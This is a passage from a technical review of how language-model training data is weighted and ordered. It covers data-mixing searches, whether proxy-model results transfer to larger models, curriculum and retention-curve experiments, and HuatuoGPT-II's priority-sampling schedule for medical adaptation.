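The main test continued the training of 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics while trying to preserve their general abilities. These are the average scores for the first of three models, which had learned from the same general text as the proxy models:

| Training | Eight general tests | Four mathematics tests | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before continued pre-training | 52.8 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
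| Mathematics data alone | 41.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| Fixed weights from RegMix | 51.4 | 29.3 | 44.0 |
| Changing weights, older rule (DBL) | 50.7 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| Changing weights, Data Mixing Agent | 54.0 | 33.0 | 47.0 |

The agent matched the mathematics gain of training on mathematics alone without the loss of general ability, but it used about twice the GPU time because the model also trained on general text. Its lead over RegMix was 3.0 points here and about 1.7 on the two models with different general text. The older rule also changes the weights during training but did no better than RegMix overall, so the agent's gain came from how it changed the weights.

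OP-MIX, the method in *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), chooses weights using the model being trained instead of separate proxy models. It trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that takes little compute to train while the model itself stays fixed, on each new source and another on the existing mixture. Averaging a medical adapter and the existing-mixture adapter in a ratio of 30 to 70 then gives a stand-in for a model trained on 30 per cent medical text. Testing a new ratio requires no further training, so OP-MIX can try many, fit the same kind of formula as Olmix and choose the best ratio. The full model then trains on that mixture. The process repeats when another source arrives, so the weights change only between stages.

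In pre-training on five sources, with models of up to 530 million parameters, OP-MIX lowered average perplexity by 6.3 per cent compared with sampling the sources in proportion to their size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. OP-MIX also beat Olmix by 5 to 6 per cent. In a second experiment, five specialised sources arrived one after another. The mixtures OP-MIX chose gave a loss 0.9 per cent higher on average than the best possible mixture, while a fixed replay share of 10 per cent gave a loss 2.9 per cent higher.

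Only the last experiment involved medicine. In it, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from instruction data for tool use, science and medicine in turn. With OP-MIX, ordinary fine-tuning reached 60.0 per cent average accuracy across the three fields. A method in which the model repeatedly generates its own training data reached 60.2 per cent but used about twenty times as much compute. This is a good result for choosing weights, but the experiment contained no medical documents, and Hu and colleagues have not shown how the averaging behaves with ten or a hundred sources.

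### Whether a small model's mixture suits a large one

Every search with proxy models assumes that mixtures rank in roughly the same order for large models as for the proxies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues call this rank invariance and tested it with 64 models of 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. According to *FastMix* (2026), Shukor and colleagues (2025) also found theoretical and experimental support for carrying mixtures over to larger models.

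Very small proxy models are less reliable. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared proxies with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. Proxies of 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation of about 0.89 or higher, but those of 1 million reached only 0.73. RegMix describes its proxies as having 1 million parameters, but Chen, Murray and colleagues examined its published code and found that they were closer to 15 million. The two groups may count parameters differently, because the RegMix count leaves out the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary entry, which holds many of the parameters in a very small model.

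Even a correlation of 0.9 does not guarantee finding the best mixture. Among randomly drawn mixtures, much of the agreement comes from the difference between bad mixtures and decent ones, but a team needs to choose among the best few. When Chen, Murray and colleagues used the exact optimum their formula predicted, the large model did worse than with a mixture shifted somewhat towards the original proportions. The predicted optimum had fitted the small models' errors as well as their useful results.

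The best mixture also shifts with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge text grows as models get larger, while the shares of mathematics and code shrink. This may be because small models need a higher weight before they learn facts at all, as in the threshold experiments with invented biographies. A search that relies on small models may therefore give a factual source too little weight. A medical team that searched with 50-million-parameter models, for example, could easily undervalue its textbooks. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes the mathematical analysis behind the biography experiments as a rare proof that the best ratio can change with size.

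One remedy is to predict how the best mixture shifts with model size. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a formula fitted only to small models gave a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model, and it worked better there than the mixture that was best at 200 million parameters. Another remedy is to search on a proxy closer in size to the target. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a search on an 8-billion-parameter model whose mixture also worked on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it did better than manual tuning. But a proxy half the size of the target loses much of the saving in compute. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues notes that a good proxy should resemble the main model in architecture, training settings and data, and that training the proxy already takes considerable compute. Short trial runs have the separate problem that they make too few passes over small sources.

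### What experts know and what a search can measure

None of these experiments compares doctors' weights with searched weights on medical text. The hand-chosen weights in the RegMix comparison came from the creators of a general dataset, so their worse results are weak evidence about expert judgement in medicine.

Doctors know things that a loss on unseen text does not capture. The loss counts every token equally, so getting a dose wrong matters no more than getting an adjective wrong. If the unseen text comes from the same sources as the training data, it contains the same outdated advice, and a model that learns this advice has a lower loss. Advertising causes a similar problem. The HuatuoGPT-II developers found that much of their medical corpus was related to advertising, which read fluently but contained little knowledge and introduced bias, so they trained a classifier to remove it.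 A search that minimised loss on the unfiltered corpus would have favoured models that were good at predicting adverts.

Choosing the target of a search takes judgement, and the choice affects the resulting weights, as the opposite mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag show. Medical experts can probably contribute most by helping to choose the target. A doctor can write or select questions that a medical model must get right, and the search can then look for weights that improve the answers. Licensing exams are an obvious starting point, although they test recall better than the ability to advise a worried patient.

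However, experts have little basis for judging how sources interact in training, how often a textbook can be repeated before it stops helping, or how these answers change with model size. They also cannot easily tell what the base model has already learned. HuatuoGPT-II started from Baichuan2, a general model that had probably already been trained on a good deal of encyclopedia text. The value of another encyclopedia depends on what it adds, and even an excellent physician could only guess at that.

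Proxy models trained from scratch also miss this, because a 50-million-parameter model cannot show which medical facts a 7-billion-parameter base model lacks. Hu and colleagues note that open models usually come without a matching small version. For a team that adapts an existing model, adapters trained on that model are therefore the more promising tool, though the OP-MIX experiments on documents used models of at most 530 million parameters. A search can take far less compute than the final training run. At the 42 minutes per model that Wettig and colleagues report, 18 proxy runs for five sources would take about 13 hours on one H100, while HuatuoGPT-II's final training run took about 770 GPU hours on older chips.

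Experts can also supply the starting point for a search, but the evidence that this helps is modest. Chen, Murray and colleagues centred their trial mixtures on three different starting points. A strong guess led to a final loss of 0.763, barely better than the 0.765 reached from the natural proportions of the data, which reflect the sizes of the sources. A weak guess was clearly worse, at 0.797.

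## Why the order of training data might matter, and what tests show

After setting its sampling weights, a team still has to choose an order for the data, and most developers shuffle it. One reason to choose a deliberate order is that a finished model retains some parts of its training stream better than others, so a team should put its best text where the model will retain it best. Experiments support this reason much better than the more common argument that a model should read easy text before hard text, as a pupil learns arithmetic before algebra.

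### The curriculum argument

The analogy comes from an experiment. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and relative clauses could nest inside one another, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". When Elman gave the network the full language from the start, it failed, even on its training sentences. It would sometimes match a verb to a subject several clauses back, then get the agreement wrong between two neighbouring words. Changing the starting values, network design and learning settings did not help.

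He then split the training into five phases. Each used 10,000 new sentences, and the network trained on them five times. The first phase contained only simple sentences, and the share of sentences with relative clauses then rose to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. This time the network learned the language and could handle sentences that were not in its training data.

In another experiment Elman used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. At first he wiped its record of earlier words after every three or four words, then lengthened the interval in each phase until the last had no limit. This also worked. Elman thought it closer to childhood, because children hear adult language from the beginning while their own memory is still growing. He did not claim that starting small always helps. On some problems a network that sees only part of the data gets stuck on a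 wrong rule, so it needs the whole range from the start.

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) generalised the idea, hypothesising that a curriculum would both speed up training and lead to a better final model. They saw it as a form of continuation method, which searches for the lowest point of a bumpy surface by finding the low point of a smoothed version, then following it while gradually restoring the bumps. The easy examples correspond to the smoothed surface.

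For a language model, the argument depends on four claims:

1. Some measurable feature of a text shows how hard it is for the model.
2. Text that the model reads early has a lasting effect on the finished model.
3. Hard text requires skills that easy text teaches.
4. A model that reads easy and hard text mixed together acquires those skills later or less well.

There is good evidence that skills build on one another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine openly available models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, combines a grammatical change with a change to capitals. The models could do most combinations only after they could do the parts. To some extent this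 had to happen, since a model that cannot form "running" cannot write it in capitals. The models also reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models.

The same result weakens the claim that mixing is a handicap. These models learned simple skills first even though nobody had sorted their training text from simple to complex. In a shuffled run, every large batch contains both easy and hard passages, so easy material is always available when the model can learn from it.

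### Easy text is not the same as general text

Developers of specialised models usually put general text first. The curriculum argument, that training should start with easier material, does not by itself justify this order, because general text is not necessarily easier. The HuatuoGPT-II developers came close to making this argument when they compared documents to textbooks and instruction data to exercises. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* reports the average loss of trained models on each part of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The loss was low on code and scientific papers, and high on general web pages, Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers.

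Loss measures how predictable a text is, so it is lower for code, which repeats fixed patterns, than for web pages, which keep changing subject and style. If a team building a programming model sorted its data from easy to hard, it would put the code, its specialised text, first. A medical team would put its abstracts near the end, along with the web pages. An easy-to-hard order can therefore be the same as a general-to-specialised order, its opposite or unrelated to it, depending on the field. A team that puts general text first needs a reason other than difficulty.

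### What happens when researchers sort text by difficulty

Edman and Bylinina (2023), in *Too Much Information*, tried a curriculum in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters (10 million in their track). They scored each text's difficulty using six features, including sentence length, punctuation and word rarity, and trained three models that differed only in the order of the texts. One model started with the easiest third, then saw the middle third and finally the hardest. Another saw the thirds in reverse, and the control saw the texts in no particular order. They tested the models on BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The easy-to-hard model scored 76.4, the hard-to-easy model 76.0 and the control 75.8.

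These scores are too close to separate the three orders. The difficulty score may have been part of the problem. Its easiest samples included strings such as "up up up up", which teach little about ordinary sentences, and its hardest included fragments of web-page code. The model did substantially better when Edman and Bylinina limited its context to 32 tokens at first and 128 later than when they used 128 throughout. This method is closer to Elman's limited memory than to his sorted sentences.

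*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (January 2026) reports a far longer test, in which researchers cut The Pile into blocks of 2,048 tokens and trained models on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. Models with 14 to 410 million parameters read the blocks either in random order or in rising order of one of three scores: the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, and the variety of the verbs. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained only in the random and verb-variety orders.

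The three scores had correlations of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.76 with trained models' loss on the blocks, so the sorted runs went roughly from easy to hard, though not in an order a schoolteacher would recognise. The word-frequency run began with the rarest words, because code and tables are full of unusual strings but are easy to predict. It ended with everyday language and junk such as long strings of one repeated letter. The mix of sources also changed during the run, with more code early, more medical abstracts around the middle and more general web text late.

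Sorting mattered for small models. With random order, models of up to 160 million parameters got worse late in the run. Their loss rose again, and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities, came to rely on a few dominant directions. The sorted runs largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters the difference had almost gone, and it was small at 1 billion too. The researchers attribute the effect to the limited capacity of small models. Accuracy on particular kinds of grammar followed a similar pattern, as these final scores on two BLiMP tests show (in per cent, by number of parameters):

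| Model size | Questions with a moved object, verb-variety order | Same test, random order | Superlative quantifiers such as "at most", word-frequency order | Same test, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 54.6 | 42.4 | 35.5 | 61.9 |
| 31M | 74.2 | 55.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| 70M | 77.5 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 75.5 |
| 160M | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 95.3 |
| 410M | 82.2 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

The verb order raised the three smallest models' scores on moved objects by 12 to 19 points, but it barely raised the 160-million model's score and slightly lowered the largest model's. The word-frequency order lowered the 70-million model's score on quantifiers by 32 points. The researchers singled out these tests because the gaps were large, which makes chance results more likely to be included. Scores also vary widely between model sizes under a single order. With the word-frequency order, the quantifier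 score fell by 19 points when the model more than doubled in size. The order by age of learning had no consistent effect on grammar.

To check whether direction mattered, the researchers trained a 31-million-parameter model with the verb order reversed. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than the easy-first model's for most of the run, and it did not show the easy-first model's late advantage. Its output layer deteriorated earlier and further than in the easy-first run, but ended much less deteriorated than under random order. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from sorting in either direction, which the curriculum argument does not predict. Sorting also changed when each source appeared, and that effect cannot be separated from difficulty without sorting within each source. The control covers only one score at one small model size, so it is only modest support for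 starting with easy text.

In September 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested a much more precise idea of what should come first. They looked at a particular skill, retrieving something from earlier in a text. If a passage has linked the invented word "dax" to 7, the model should predict 7 when "dax" comes up again. To do this it must link each word to what followed it, find the earlier occurrence and carry the answer forward. They selected training text that exercises these operations and gave a 160-million-parameter model the same selected text as its warm-up in three orders. After 2.5 billion tokens, perplexity on unseen text was as follows:

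| Order of the same warm-up text | All text | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking and finding together, then finding alone | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
| The two kinds interleaved | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Finding alone, then the two together | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

The three warm-up orders differ by 0.4 per cent at most, with one run per order, and their ranking is reversed on web text. This is close to noise. They also compared the full method, which moves selected text to the front, with ordinary training on the same data, three times, each from a new starting point. After 3 billion tokens, the full method's perplexity was lower by 1.26, 1.58 and 1.00 per cent. Moving useful text forward therefore probably has some effect early in training, but the size of the gain varied between runs by more than the gap between the three warm-up orders.

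In a longer run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model read 1.2 billion selected tokens at the start and then continued as usual to 100 billion tokens. Its final perplexity was 12.503, compared with 12.558 for ordinary training. Chen, Cheng and colleagues point out that, at 82 billion tokens, it had already beaten the ordinary model's final result. This may not amount to an 18 per cent saving in tokens, because an ordinary run planned for 82 billion tokens would have lowered its learning rate sooner and might well have ended at about the same level. The ordinary model improved only from 12.604 to 12.558 over its last 18 billion tokens, while its learning rate was falling to its minimum. The lasting advantage is interesting, but it amounts to 0.4 per cent in a single pair of runs.

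### Why a model keeps some batches better than others

Later training overwrites much of what a model learned earlier, which is a problem for the claim that early text shapes the finished model. In an extreme case from the loss-multiplier experiment, a model trained on all its mathematics before its knowledge text could barely solve word problems by the end of training.

Something milder happens even when every batch comes from the same mixture. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured it in three steps:

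1. They trained a model on randomly drawn batches and kept a record of their order.
2. They froze the finished model.
3. They ran it over the same batches again, in the original order, and computed its loss on each one.

The third step produces the training re-evaluation curve. Its value at step *t* is *L*(*B*ₜ; *θ*ₜₒₜₐₗ), the loss of the final parameters *θ*ₜₒₜₐₗ on *B*ₜ, the batch from that step. An ordinary training curve instead records the loss on each batch when the model first reads it. If the model retained all its batches equally, the re-evaluation curve would be flat. In practice, the loss on early batches is about as high as on unseen text. The curve then dips and, depending on the learning rate, may rise again before the end.

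The reason lies in the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes of the parameters. Nearly all large models use AdamW. At each step AdamW shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction and then adds a new adjustment. The finished parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the adjustments, in which the one from step *i* has this weight:

weight of step *i* = *η*ᵢ*λ* × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₁*λ*) × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₂*λ*) × … up to the last step

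Here *η* is the learning rate at each step and *λ* is the weight decay, which controls the shrinking. If a run has 10,000 steps and *ηλ* stays at 0.001, an adjustment made at the halfway point shrinks to 0.7 per cent of its original size by the end. If the learning rate instead falls close to zero, the last adjustments hardly shrink but are tiny to begin with, so the best-retained batches lie somewhere between the start and end of the run.

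Shrinking is not the whole explanation. An early adjustment can also lose its usefulness because the rest of the model has changed around it. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this with a second factor, and predict the shape of the curve with a short formula:

predicted curve = 1 − √*c*(*t*) × *t*ᵐ

In this formula, *t* is the fraction of the run completed, *c*(*t*) is the weight from the previous formula, rescaled to a maximum of one, and *m* sets how strongly early batches fade. *m* is larger when there are more training tokens per parameter and when the optimiser's memory is shorter. In a run with 20 tokens per parameter and an average memory of 30 per cent of the run, *m* is about 3.9. The factor *t*ᵐ is then 0.004 a quarter of the way through, 0.07 at the halfway point and 0.42 after 80 per cent. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the predicted low point comes at about 89 per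 cent.

They fitted *m* on models of 111 million parameters, and the predicted shapes still correlated at about 0.98 with the measured curves at 3.3 billion. A team can therefore work out where its own curve will be lowest before training. It could also design a learning-rate schedule that makes the curve flat, so that the model retains every batch equally. However, the rate would have to fall very steeply, and earlier experiments had found that such schedules give worse models. Some forgetting seems useful in pre-training, since early updates are computed while the model is still poor.

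### Where to put the good text

If the curve measures how well the model retains text from each position, good text should help most where the curve is lowest. Bergsma and colleagues tested this with models of 610 million parameters. They trained each model on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend that was 30 per cent program code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the blend in a different tenth of the run each time.

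In every case the loss on unseen code-heavy text was lowest when the blend sat at the low point of the curve. The best position was the final tenth of the run when the learning rate fell steadily to zero, and before the drop when the rate fell suddenly to 1 per cent of its peak after 70 per cent of the run. After that drop, the adjustments are too small for the model to keep much of what it sees, even though the ordinary training loss falls sharply and makes the end look like the ideal place for good text.

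The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For each schedule, the losses on code-heavy text, including those of models trained on no code, fell within a range of roughly 0.15, and position explains part of that range. If position explained even half of it, the effect would be a 7 or 8 per cent difference in perplexity, many times the 0.4 per cent from reordering the warm-up text. That would be large enough to matter when a team has only a little good text.

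Spreading the code evenly over the run beat placing it at any single position except the best one, so a team that guesses the position badly will do worse than one that shuffles. Placing the code at the low point also harmed performance on general text the most, because it displaced general text from the part of the run that the model retains best. For a medical team that also needs a competent general model, putting all the textbooks at the low point would improve medical ability at the expense of general ability, so an even mixture looks like a sensible default.

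The account also explains some published results. Meta's developers finished training Llama 3 on school mathematics problems and saw strong gains in the 8-billion-parameter model but none in the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this phase covered 40 million tokens in the larger model, at 16 million tokens per batch, which allowed only about three weight updates at a learning rate already close to zero. The model could hardly have learned anything from the problems, however good they were. In two other recipes, developers switched to better data for the final 40 per cent of one run and the final 5.7 per cent of another, and both phases line up with the predicted low part of the curve. These explanations were calculated after the fact, and nobody retrained the models to check them.

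The researchers also tested position in continued pre-training. They took a model of 3.9 billion parameters, already trained on 900 billion tokens, and trained it on 18 billion more, inserting 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting it halfway gave better results on mathematical web text at all three learning rates. However, the losses differed by less than 0.01, and if position made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of halfway winning all three comparisons. At the highest learning rate, the model ended up worse than before the extra training, even with the text inserted halfway. Inserting the same text about 97 per cent of the way through the original pre-training worked as well as the best of these runs and didn't require tuning a new learning rate.

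These results come from models of up to 3.9 billion parameters and text about code or mathematics. Bergsma and colleagues did not test whether facts behave like reasoning, or whether instruction data behaves like documents. The curve also compares training positions only within one set-up, so a team cannot use it to choose between learning-rate schedules. It measures a weaker form of memory than word-for-word recall. Earlier research on passages that models reproduce verbatim found that their position in training made little difference.

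### The best text last, the newest text last

Ending with good text also helped when researchers ordered web pages by quality. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, ordered pages in various ways using quality scores that developers had already computed for filtering. They then trained models from scratch on each ordering. Runs that ended on the highest-scoring tenth consistently did better, with a sharp rise in performance at the end. Runs that ended on low-scoring pages usually did worse than a shuffled run. Putting the best pages first had almost no benefit by itself, perhaps because it left poorer ones for the end.

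If pages are strictly sorted from low to high quality, the model may forget what it learned from the early ones. Dai and colleagues therefore looked for orders that cycle through the full range of quality several times. For twelve pages ranked from 1 (worst) to 12 (best), their folded order is 1, 4, 7, 10, then 2, 5, 8, 11, then 3, 6, 9, 12. A zigzag version reverses the middle cycle to 11, 8, 5, 2, which avoids sudden falls in quality between cycles. They also shuffled pages within small windows so that a batch would not consist of nearly identical material.

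Their best method kept a mostly rising order and used the zigzag only around a few points. It beat both random order and a strict sort in models from 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Its lead grew with model size, whereas the effect of sorting by linguistic scores faded in larger models. The most likely reason is that this study sorted pages by quality, while the linguistic scores measured difficulty. A quality score ranks pages by how much a model should learn from them, and under the retention account, high-scoring pages help most near the end of training. How hard a page is to predict is a weaker guide to its value.

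Text can also be ordered by date, which needs no score. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) documents how the length, subject and style of web text change over the years. It also reports that models trained on older text do worse on newer text than models trained on newer text do on older text. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (ICML 2026) compares 6-billion-parameter models trained on successive web snapshots in chronological order with models trained on the same kind of text in shuffled order.

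The chronological and shuffled models did equally well on general language understanding and common knowledge. On more than 7,000 questions about facts that change with time, the chronological models consistently gave more up-to-date answers and matched facts to the right period more precisely, but they forgot some of the older history. The shuffled models did best on older facts, possibly because those facts had come up more often across the snapshots. General benchmarks alone would not have shown these differences.

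A medical model should give this year's treatment guideline rather than the one from ten years ago, and it is more likely to do so if it was trained on the new one last. But anatomy and most of physiology do not change, so forgetting older text about them would only do harm. A team could shuffle its textbooks on stable subjects through the whole run and use chronological order only for material that goes out of date.

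## Priority sampling: shifting from documents to instructions within one run

In HuatuoGPT-II's one-stage adaptation, a language model first rewrites the medical documents as questions and answers, so that every item in the run has the same format. Priority sampling then arranges the rewritten documents and the instruction data in a single stream, in which documents dominate at first and gradually run out.

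The developers argued that simply shuffling all the data together could weaken the finished model, citing Meta's paper on Llama 2. The direct evidence for priority sampling comes from their own tests.

### Rewriting documents as questions and answers

The web pages came from C4 and Wudao, an English and a Chinese collection, and the literature from PubMed and Chinese papers. The books were mainly textbooks and the book section of The Pile, and the encyclopedias were Wikipedia and a Chinese medical encyclopedia. The developers turned this material into training items in five steps:

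1. A program counted the medical terms in each text, using Chinese and English word lists, and kept the texts in which such terms were frequent.
2. It split these texts into sentences and moved a window along them to form fragments of limited length. The fragments overlap, so no information is lost at the edges.
3. A classifier removed adverts and other poor text. ChatGPT had picked out the bad examples on which it was trained.
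4. Another model converted each fragment into a vector that represents its meaning, and the program deleted fragments that were nearly the same as others.
5. A language model wrote a question about each remaining fragment and a detailed answer based on it.

A fragment containing "Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" might become the question "What should a patient on warfarin watch for?" and an answer that explains the bleeding risk. The project's code page, FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT2, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (2023), lists 5,286,308 rewritten pairs and 142,248 instruction items. Each of these items has one question and one answer, so the developers added ShareGPT, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT, to teach the model to answer follow-up questions.

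After the rewriting, the loss covers only answers throughout the run, even when training moves from documents to instruction data. The rewriting also evens out differences of language and genre. Wang and colleagues, who rewrote the Apollo documents in the same way, did so for another reason, citing research which found that training on raw documents gives a model knowledge but badly damages its ability to answer questions.

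Rewriting also has drawbacks. Training on a raw fragment makes the model predict every sentence in it, but an answer covers only what the question asks about, so some facts probably drop out. The rewriting model may also ignore the fragment and answer from memory. HuatuoGPT-II looks for such cases with two checks, the simpler of which compares the words in the answer with those in the fragment. This catches off-topic answers, but it could easily miss one that reuses the fragment's words and gives the wrong dose.

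Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object in *CareBot* that synthetic text on this scale can introduce a lot of incorrect knowledge that agrees with GPT-4 but not with human experts, and that it is expensive to produce. They kept the documents for their own medical model as plain text.

### Drawing from a shrinking pool

Once every item has the same format, the developers put them all into one pool and give each a priority, written *π*. The next item comes from the pool at random, with these odds:

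probability that item *x* comes next = *π*(*x*) ÷ (sum of the priorities of all unread items)

The priorities stay fixed during the run, but the mixture shifts from documents to instructions because each item leaves the pool once the model has read it, and high-priority items tend to run out first. Suppose a pool holds four documents with priority 8 and four instruction items with priority 1. The documents account for 32 of the total priority of 36, so the first item drawn is a document with a probability of 89 per cent. If the first three items drawn are all documents, the last document has priority 8 and the instruction items have a combined priority of 4, so the probability of drawing that document next is 67 per cent. Once it is drawn, only instruction items are left.

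The developers set the priority of each source to *β*^*K*, where *K* is the source's level in their ranking and *β* is a single number that controls how much priority differs between levels. Web pages have the highest priority, followed by literature, encyclopedias and books, an order the developers chose with the help of medical experts. Instruction data has the lowest priority, so it tends to come last.

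Documents have three sampling epochs and instruction items have one. One way to fit this into the rule is to put three copies of each document into the pool. The three copies of a web page would then mostly be sampled early in the run, quite close together, and those of a textbook passage mostly later. In three ordinary epochs, the model would instead train on everything else before repeating a passage.

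The order does not depend on how the model is doing, so software can work it out in advance. The code page provides priority sampling as a pre-processing script, and an ordinary training program then reads the sorted data in order. Software can also avoid recomputing the sum of priorities millions of times by giving each item a random number *r* between 0 and 1, calculating *r*^(1/*π*) and sorting the items by the result, largest first. If two items both draw 0.5, the one with priority 16 gets 0.96 and the one with priority 2 gets 0.71, so the first comes earlier. Each possible order has exactly the same probability as it would if items were drawn one at a time.

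### How quickly each source runs out

With millions of items, random variation averages out and the schedule becomes predictable. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of unread items in source *i*, *π*ᵢ the priority of each of those items, and *T* the sum of the priorities of all unread items.

1. The next item comes from source *i* with probability *n*ᵢ*π*ᵢ ÷ *T*, so on average each draw reduces *n*ᵢ by that amount.
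2. As a fraction of the source's unread items, the reduction is *π*ᵢ ÷ *T*.
3. At any moment *T* is the same for every source. A source with priority 16 therefore always loses its unread items at eight times the proportional rate of a source with priority 2.
4. Let *u* be the unread fraction of a source with priority 1, whether or not the pool contains one. A source that always shrinks *π*ᵢ times as fast, in proportion, has the unread fraction

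unread fraction of source *i* = *u*^(*π*ᵢ)

As the run proceeds, *u* falls from 1 to 0. When *u* reaches 0.9, a source with priority 1 has 90 per cent of its items left, while a source with priority 16 has 19 per cent.

For HuatuoGPT-II, suppose that the five levels are one step apart and that instruction data has *K* = 0. With *β* = 2, the priorities are then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the formula gives the following schedule:

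| Source | Priority | Already read when half the web pages are gone | Already read when half the books are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 16 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Literature | 8 | 29% | 94% |
| Encyclopedias | 4 | 16% | 75% |
| Books | 2 | 8% | 50% |
| Instruction data | 1 | 4% | 29% |

*β* determines how much the sources overlap. When the model has trained on 90 per cent of one source, it has trained on 68 per cent of the source with the next-highest priority if *β* is 2, 44 per cent if *β* is 4 and 21 per cent if *β* is 10. At *β* = 1 all priorities are equal and the data is shuffled as usual. At very large values the order approaches a strict sequence, with each source finished before the next begins. Values between 0 and 1 reverse the ranking, so instruction data tends to come first.

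### Apollo's schedule, worked through

Wang and colleagues used the same sampling rule for Apollo with only two priorities, 16 for documents and 2 for instruction data. The run uses about 2,054 million document tokens once and 482 million instruction tokens twice, for a total of 3,018 million tokens, of which 964 million are instruction data. The calculation below assumes that both copies of each instruction item are in the pool from the start.

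Under a plain shuffle, instruction data would make up 964 ÷ 3,018, or 32 per cent, of every part of the run. With the priorities, its share at the start is

(964 × 2) ÷ (964 × 2 + 2,054 × 16) = 5.5 per cent

After that, the unread fraction is *u*^16 for the documents and *u*^2 for the instruction data, so the second is always the eighth root of the first. When the model has read half of the documents, the unread fraction of the instruction data is the eighth root of 0.5, or 0.917, so the model has read 8 per cent of the instruction data.

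| Documents already read | Instruction data already read | Part of the run completed | Instruction share of the next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8% | 37% | 10% |
| 90% | 25% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 44% | 81% | 77% |

These figures are correct as shares of tokens whatever the average item lengths, because a source with shorter items has correspondingly more of them for the same number of tokens. They are correct as shares of the items drawn only if items have equal length. Instruction items make up more than 5.5 per cent of the first draws if they are shorter than documents.

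Most of the shift happens late in the run. The instruction share only doubles over the first third and passes 50 per cent after about 76 per cent of the run. A few percentage points later, the documents have nearly run out. In the last fifth, the model reads about 570 million tokens of instruction data and 30 million of documents, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning. With an abrupt switch, the documents would have ended after 68 per cent of the run. By that point under priority sampling, the model has read nearly 90 per cent of the documents and a quarter of the instruction data.

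Only the ratio between the priorities affects the order, so 8 and 1 would produce the same schedule as 16 and 2. A smaller ratio makes the transition more gradual. With priorities of 4 and 2, instruction data would make up 19 per cent of the stream at the start, and training would have used 68 per cent of the instruction data by the time 90 per cent of the documents were gone.

If continued training follows the retention curve that Bergsma and colleagues measured in pre-training, this schedule puts instruction data where the model retains it best, but it also puts half of the medical documents in the first 37 per cent of the run, where retention is poor. HuatuoGPT-II's ranking reduces this loss by putting web pages in the weak positions and books in the better ones. Apollo gives its clinical guidelines the same priority as its web text and spreads both through the stream in the same way.

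### What the HuatuoGPT-II tests separate

The finished model was strong for its time. On fifteen Chinese medical licensing exams, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 64.5 per cent, compared with 58.6 for GPT-4 and 53.4 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a general chat model built on the same base. Four licensed physicians compared its answers to single questions with GPT-4's. They preferred HuatuoGPT-II in 38 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 24 per cent, and the rest were ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, HuatuoGPT-II won 58 per cent, so the automatic comparison seems to have overstated its advantage. It was much weaker in English, scoring 45.2 per cent on US licensing questions against ChatGPT's 56.7.

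These scores are for the whole recipe, including five million medical items that the general models did not have in that form. To test one-stage adaptation on its own, the developers trained the same base model in the usual two stages, with the same medical corpus and instruction data, and another model on the instruction data alone. The one-stage model did better than the two-stage model on a range of benchmarks, and its largest advantage was in the quality of its answers to patients. In multi-turn conversations, the two-stage model did worse than even the model trained only on instruction data. The developers concluded that the usual two-stage training may harm performance.

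That conclusion is too broad for a single comparison. *InfiMed2* (2026) reports the opposite for a newer medical model that handles both images and text and keeps its stages separate. With matched fine-tuning, models that first had continued pre-training scored higher on average than models with fine-tuning alone, at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The benefit was uneven, since the smaller model gained 3.35 points on MedXpertQA-MM but lost 2.01 on OmniMedVQA, a broader test. There was no merged run to compare with, so the result does not count against one-stage adaptation, but it does make it less likely that a separate document stage is harmful in itself.

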